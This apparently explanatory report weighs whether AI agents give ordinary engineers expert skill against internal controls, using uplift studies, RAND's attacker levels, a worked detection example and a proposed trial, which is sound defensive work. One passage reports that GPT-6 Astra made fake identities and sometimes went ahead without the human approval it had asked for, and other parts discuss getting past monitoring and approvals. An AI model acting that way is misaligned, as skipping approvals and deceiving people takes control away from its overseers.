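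An alternative is to ask experts what a model's benchmark score implies about real attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated the yearly harm from each kind as:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

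They first used crime reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI. They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

One of the nine models concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small companies, steal their data and lock their files for ransom. Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step to estimate an overall chance of 6.4% without AI.

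One of the steps is lateral movement, which means getting from the first compromised computer to others on the network. The estimate for this step went as follows:

1. Without AI, the researchers judged that a group that had already gained high-level privileges would succeed 65% of the time, with a plausible range of 50% to 80%.
2. They chose Cybench, a benchmark of 40 CTF challenges, to represent a model's ability at this step. They acknowledge that it isn't an ideal fit, as only a few of its tasks involve more than one server.
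3. They took the best score at the time, 55% by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimated the chance of success for a group with a model that good. The most likely value was 70%, with a range of 45% to 86%.

If nothing else changed, this would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from 6.4% to 6.9% (6.4% × 70 ÷ 65). The two ends of the range would give 4.4% and 8.5%. The estimate is therefore compatible with AI lowering the chance of success, leaving it unchanged, or raising it by about a third.

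The range also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Nine human experts made estimates for this attack, but the published figures with AI come from a language model simulating five experts. The model's estimates of probabilities like this one were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Even close agreement wouldn't show that either was right, because no objective data link benchmark scores to uplift, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

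The models also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards, and they don't include new defences that companies might adopt in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which step they disagree about.

Across the nine kinds of attack, the estimates show no consistent tendency for AI to help less skilled attackers more. This differs from the pattern in the human studies but isn't strong evidence against that pattern, because the nine models compare different attacks on different targets, while the human studies gave people of different skill the same task. For eight of the nine models, the estimates of AI's effect also came only from the simulated experts. The human studies are a better guide to who gains more, even though most of them are small.

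## What the results imply for an engineer facing internal controls

No published study has given ordinary engineers an AI agent and a normal staff account, then measured how many got past their company's controls. Any answer has to be inferred from studies of other people doing other tasks, and its reliability depends on how closely those people resemble engineers and those tasks resemble getting past a company's controls.

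### Which participants resemble an engineer

Technical participants are a closer match for an engineer than novices are. Meta's non-experts could all use a Linux terminal, and RAND's technical participants were fairly advanced computer users.

AI helped RAND's technical participants less than it helped novices on the easiest attack chain, but someone who starts with more skill can still end up more capable after a smaller gain.

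The trial also tested chatbots, and agents may change who benefits most. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical users may find installing and running Claude Code daunting. Engineers wouldn't, and many already use a coding agent at work. Suppose 95% of engineers but only half of novices can get an agent running, and it then solves a task 90% of the time. About 86% of engineers would succeed, compared with 45% of novices. Agents could therefore eliminate or even reverse the skill-levelling seen in the chatbot studies, at least until they become easier to install.

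Engineers also differ widely in their access. Someone who runs the company's servers may already have administrator's rights on systems that a website developer can't open. The server engineer doesn't need AI to gain those rights, and the main obstacles left are approvals and monitoring.

### How an employee's position differs

Most participants in the hacking studies had to find a way in, but an engineer already has a working account, which is valuable to an attacker. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four ways, including the misuse of valid accounts. Such misuse can include outsiders using stolen passwords, so it isn't a count of disloyal staff.

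Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes scoring models on a live Windows network both with and without login details. The difference between a model's two scores would be a rough measure of how much an agent gains by starting with an insider's account.

An engineer also knows which systems hold valuable data and who approves what. AISI's agents had to work out the layout of Zero Energy, whereas an engineer could describe their employer's network to an agent at the start. This knowledge might be the engineer's most useful contribution, but no study has measured its effect.

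On the other hand, the company knows who its engineers are and can log what they do, so an engineer may get only one attempt.

### What it takes to defeat each control

Internal controls differ in what a person needs to get past them.

| What the person needs | Examples of controls | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Access rights, separation between users' data | Several tests of agents, including one that started with ordinary staff access |
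| Another person's consent | A second approval for a payment or software change | No uplift study |
| To go unnoticed | Logging, monitoring, a security team's response | Some data on alerts, but no test against a responding team |

The evidence is strongest for controls that depend on technical skill. Agents succeeded on Zero Energy, and one found a serious flaw in AISI's own cloud platform using a researcher's ordinary access. AISI reports that every model it used on that platform found something worth fixing, so finding problems there didn't require the best model. OpenAI reports that in one test of known browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra also found two that nobody had reported and used them in its attack.

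An engineer may not need advanced techniques to get past internal controls. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), security and AI experts rated how feasible various attacks were for attackers of different ability. They judged that even the least capable could exploit exposed login details and misconfigured systems. If an engineer could already get past a control this way, AI adds little uplift, but the control is still weak.

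A company's own AI tools can also weaken its access controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might reveal information to staff who aren't authorised to see it. An employee wouldn't need hacking skills to get information this way.

Approvals are different because a colleague has to agree. Technical skill doesn't help an engineer get around this requirement unless the software that enforces it has a flaw. Some companies forbid unapproved changes but have no software that blocks them, so an engineer there can make one without AI or a colleague's approval.

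An engineer might also deceive the colleague. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the least capable attackers could use social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). AI could make a false request more convincing, but the hacking studies didn't test whether it helps people obtain approvals. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra created fake identities in simulations and sometimes continued without the human approval it had requested. The skipped approvals are a reason to enforce approvals in software when agents do the work, but the fake identities don't show that Astra could persuade an alert colleague.

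Monitoring is the largest gap in the evidence. Irregular's short challenges test evasion separately, which is useful because a model could be good at breaking into systems and bad at avoiding detection. However, a short challenge can't show whether an agent would go unnoticed for hours on a network where people investigate alerts. AISI's cloud exercise came closer to testing this, but it is unclear whether a security team could have stopped the agent in time.

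### A worked example

Suppose an engineer has to complete a technical step and avoid being noticed until the attack is finished. Their overall chance of success is:

chance of success = chance of completing the technical step × chance of going unnoticed

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates from any study.

| Situation | Technical step | Going unnoticed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
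| Engineer without AI | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Engineer with AI | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| With AI and better detection | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| With AI that attracts attention | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| With AI that also improves stealth | 90% | 50% | 45% |

AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 18% without making the engineer any harder to notice. If two engineers a year tried this, the company could expect one success about every 50 years without AI and about every three years with it.

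Better detection removes most of that increase. If the chance of going unnoticed falls from 20% to 5%, the engineer succeeds 4.5% of the time with AI and 0.25% without it. AI still multiplies the success rate by 18, but the gain falls from 17 percentage points to about 4. To bring the risk back to the original 1%, the company would have to catch nearly 99% of attempts in time.

AI could help or hurt stealth, because a fast agent gives a security team less time to react but an aggressive one may set off alerts. In the table, with the same technical skill, overall success is 9% if the agent attracts attention and 45% if it helps the engineer avoid attention.

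The chance of completing the technical step and the chance of going unnoticed may also be linked. Someone who makes many failed attempts is more likely to set off an alert, so AI that reduces failures could also make detection less likely. The chance of going unnoticed should therefore be estimated for people who complete the technical step, and it may differ between those with AI and those without.

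If the attack also needs a colleague's approval, and the engineer has a 10% chance of getting it improperly, the overall chance of success falls to 0.1% without AI and 1.8% with it. A second approver can therefore add a lot of protection even when every engineer has an expert's technical skill, as long as they can't bypass the approval system.

"Unnoticed" here means not noticed in time to stop the attack. A company that identifies the culprit the next morning may deter other employees, but it won't get back data the culprit has already passed on.

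### What "expert-level" means

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of attacker capability, called operational capacities. RAND consulted security and AI specialists to develop them, with the aim of helping AI companies protect their models from theft. Each level describes a whole operation, including its people, time and money.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
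|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals; also includes insiders | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in relevant professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

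For a single engineer, OC2 is the most sensible meaning of "expert-level". OC3 would require the engineer to match a team of ten.

The human trials don't show non-experts reaching OC2. Nearly all of RAND's participants, using chatbots from 2025, failed the harder attack chains, but they had only eight hours, while OC2 assumes several weeks.

The best agents of late 2026 have probably reached OC2 in technical skill, at least on networks where nobody responds to an attack. On Zero Energy, they found a route that specialists had missed. They may be better than OC2 at some technical work, but it is hard to judge by how much without results from human experts on the same network. Nobody has shown that an engineer with one of these agents can operate at OC2 on a monitored network.

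The agents have also weakened the scale's link between skill and the time and money an attack takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy was well within OC1's limits for both. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 because of their access, but notes that they have much less expertise and fewer resources than the outside groups at that level. It groups the two together because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the specific measures differ. An engineer with a capable agent could have an insider's access and OC2's technical skill, so a company that has planned for unskilled insiders may be underprepared.

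Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced these definitions unchanged in July 2026. But they held their main expert workshop in May 2025, almost a year before Sperisen and colleagues' agents solved RAND's challenges. The experts' ratings may therefore understate what people at the lower levels can now do.

### Should employers assume that any engineer has expert skill?

Employers have good reasons to assume so when they design technical controls. The NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow. Replacing an old system or reorganising access rights can take longer than the few months between new models,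 so an employer that waits for a trial with engineers may start too late.

Anthropic reports that engineers without security training obtained an exploit overnight, but it gives no success rate. A security team still has to plan for the engineer who succeeds as well as the many who fail.

Sceptics can reply that these results don't show what would happen in a monitored workplace. AISI says, in a passage Mathur quotes, that an attacker would have to get initial access and "avoid or outpace" detection or a responding security team. An engineer already has access but still has to deal with the security team, and also needs a model that will cooperate and a way to run it on the company's network.

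Treating every engineer as a potential expert attacker also has drawbacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, one for each of the five levels of attacker. The first two mostly follow normal good practice and impose few constraints on staff. Formal insider-threat programmes begin at the third, where the constraints become noticeable. A small company with little worth stealing might reasonably decide that slower work would hurt it more than the attacks these controls would prevent.

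The sceptics are right that nobody can yet estimate how often engineers would succeed against a good security team, but an employer can stop relying on its staff's lack of skill for protection without that estimate. If a company has left a flaw unfixed because nobody on the staff would know how to exploit it, the agent tests are enough reason to fix it. The tests are much weaker grounds for restricting everyone's work or for assuming that monitoring no longer helps.

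### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would recruit software engineers with no experience of offensive security and give them ordinary staff accounts on a realistic simulated company network. They would do normal work there for a week or two, both to learn the systems and to give the security team normal activity to compare with an attack. The researchers would then randomly assign them to attempt the same goals with or without an AI agent. Both groups could search the web, but the researchers would have to block AI tools for the group without an agent.

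The trial should also include offensive security experts without AI, as the standard for "expert-level", and the agent working alone.

Each type of control needs its own goal. One goal could require access to another department's data, and a second could require an unauthorised change that needs a colleague's approval. Actors could play the colleagues, as long as they also received plenty of legitimate requests and didn't know which ones were part of the test.

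The security team should be able to investigate alerts, suspend accounts and disconnect machines, but it shouldn't know who is attacking or when. Most staff on the network should be doing harmless work, so that the researchers can count false accusations as well as missed attacks. If they counted only missed attacks, a team could get a perfect result by suspending everyone, which would leave a real company unable to work.

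Sperisen and colleagues note that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The trial would therefore need several security teams, each facing engineers from every group. Otherwise, one unusually good team could make the agent look weak. Repeating some attempts without the security team would show how much of the protection came from the team and how much from the technical controls.

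The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If the true success rates were 1% without an agent and 18% with one, as in the worked example, it would need about 43 engineers per group by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If better detection cut those rates to 0.25% and 4.5%, it would need about 198. The formula is only approximate when successes are this rare, but a good security team does make uplift harder to measure.

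Recording success on the technical step separately from detection would help. A rise in success from 5% to 90% would be obvious with very few participants, even if the security team later stopped most of them. Recording the time from the first suspicious action to the team's response would also let an employer compare it with its own team's response time.

Proving that engineers with agents match experts would take more people. If both groups succeeded 18% of the time, an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points would need about 250 people in each group for 80% power. Recruiting 250 offensive security experts isn't realistic, so a first trial would probably need to use a wider margin or compare partial progress on the tasks.

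The model shouldn't change partway through. Some engineers should use its public version and others should use a version without cyber safeguards, because an employee may have access only to the public one.

AISI already plans to test attacks that start inside the network as well as outside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI also wanted to simulate networks with real-time incident response. These plans cover much of the network and its defences, but they do not cover the engineers.

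AISI could run a pilot on the staging copy of its research platform. It could give 20 researchers from outside its security teams an agent and their usual access, give another 20 the same access without an agent, and have its security staff respond to alerts as they normally would.
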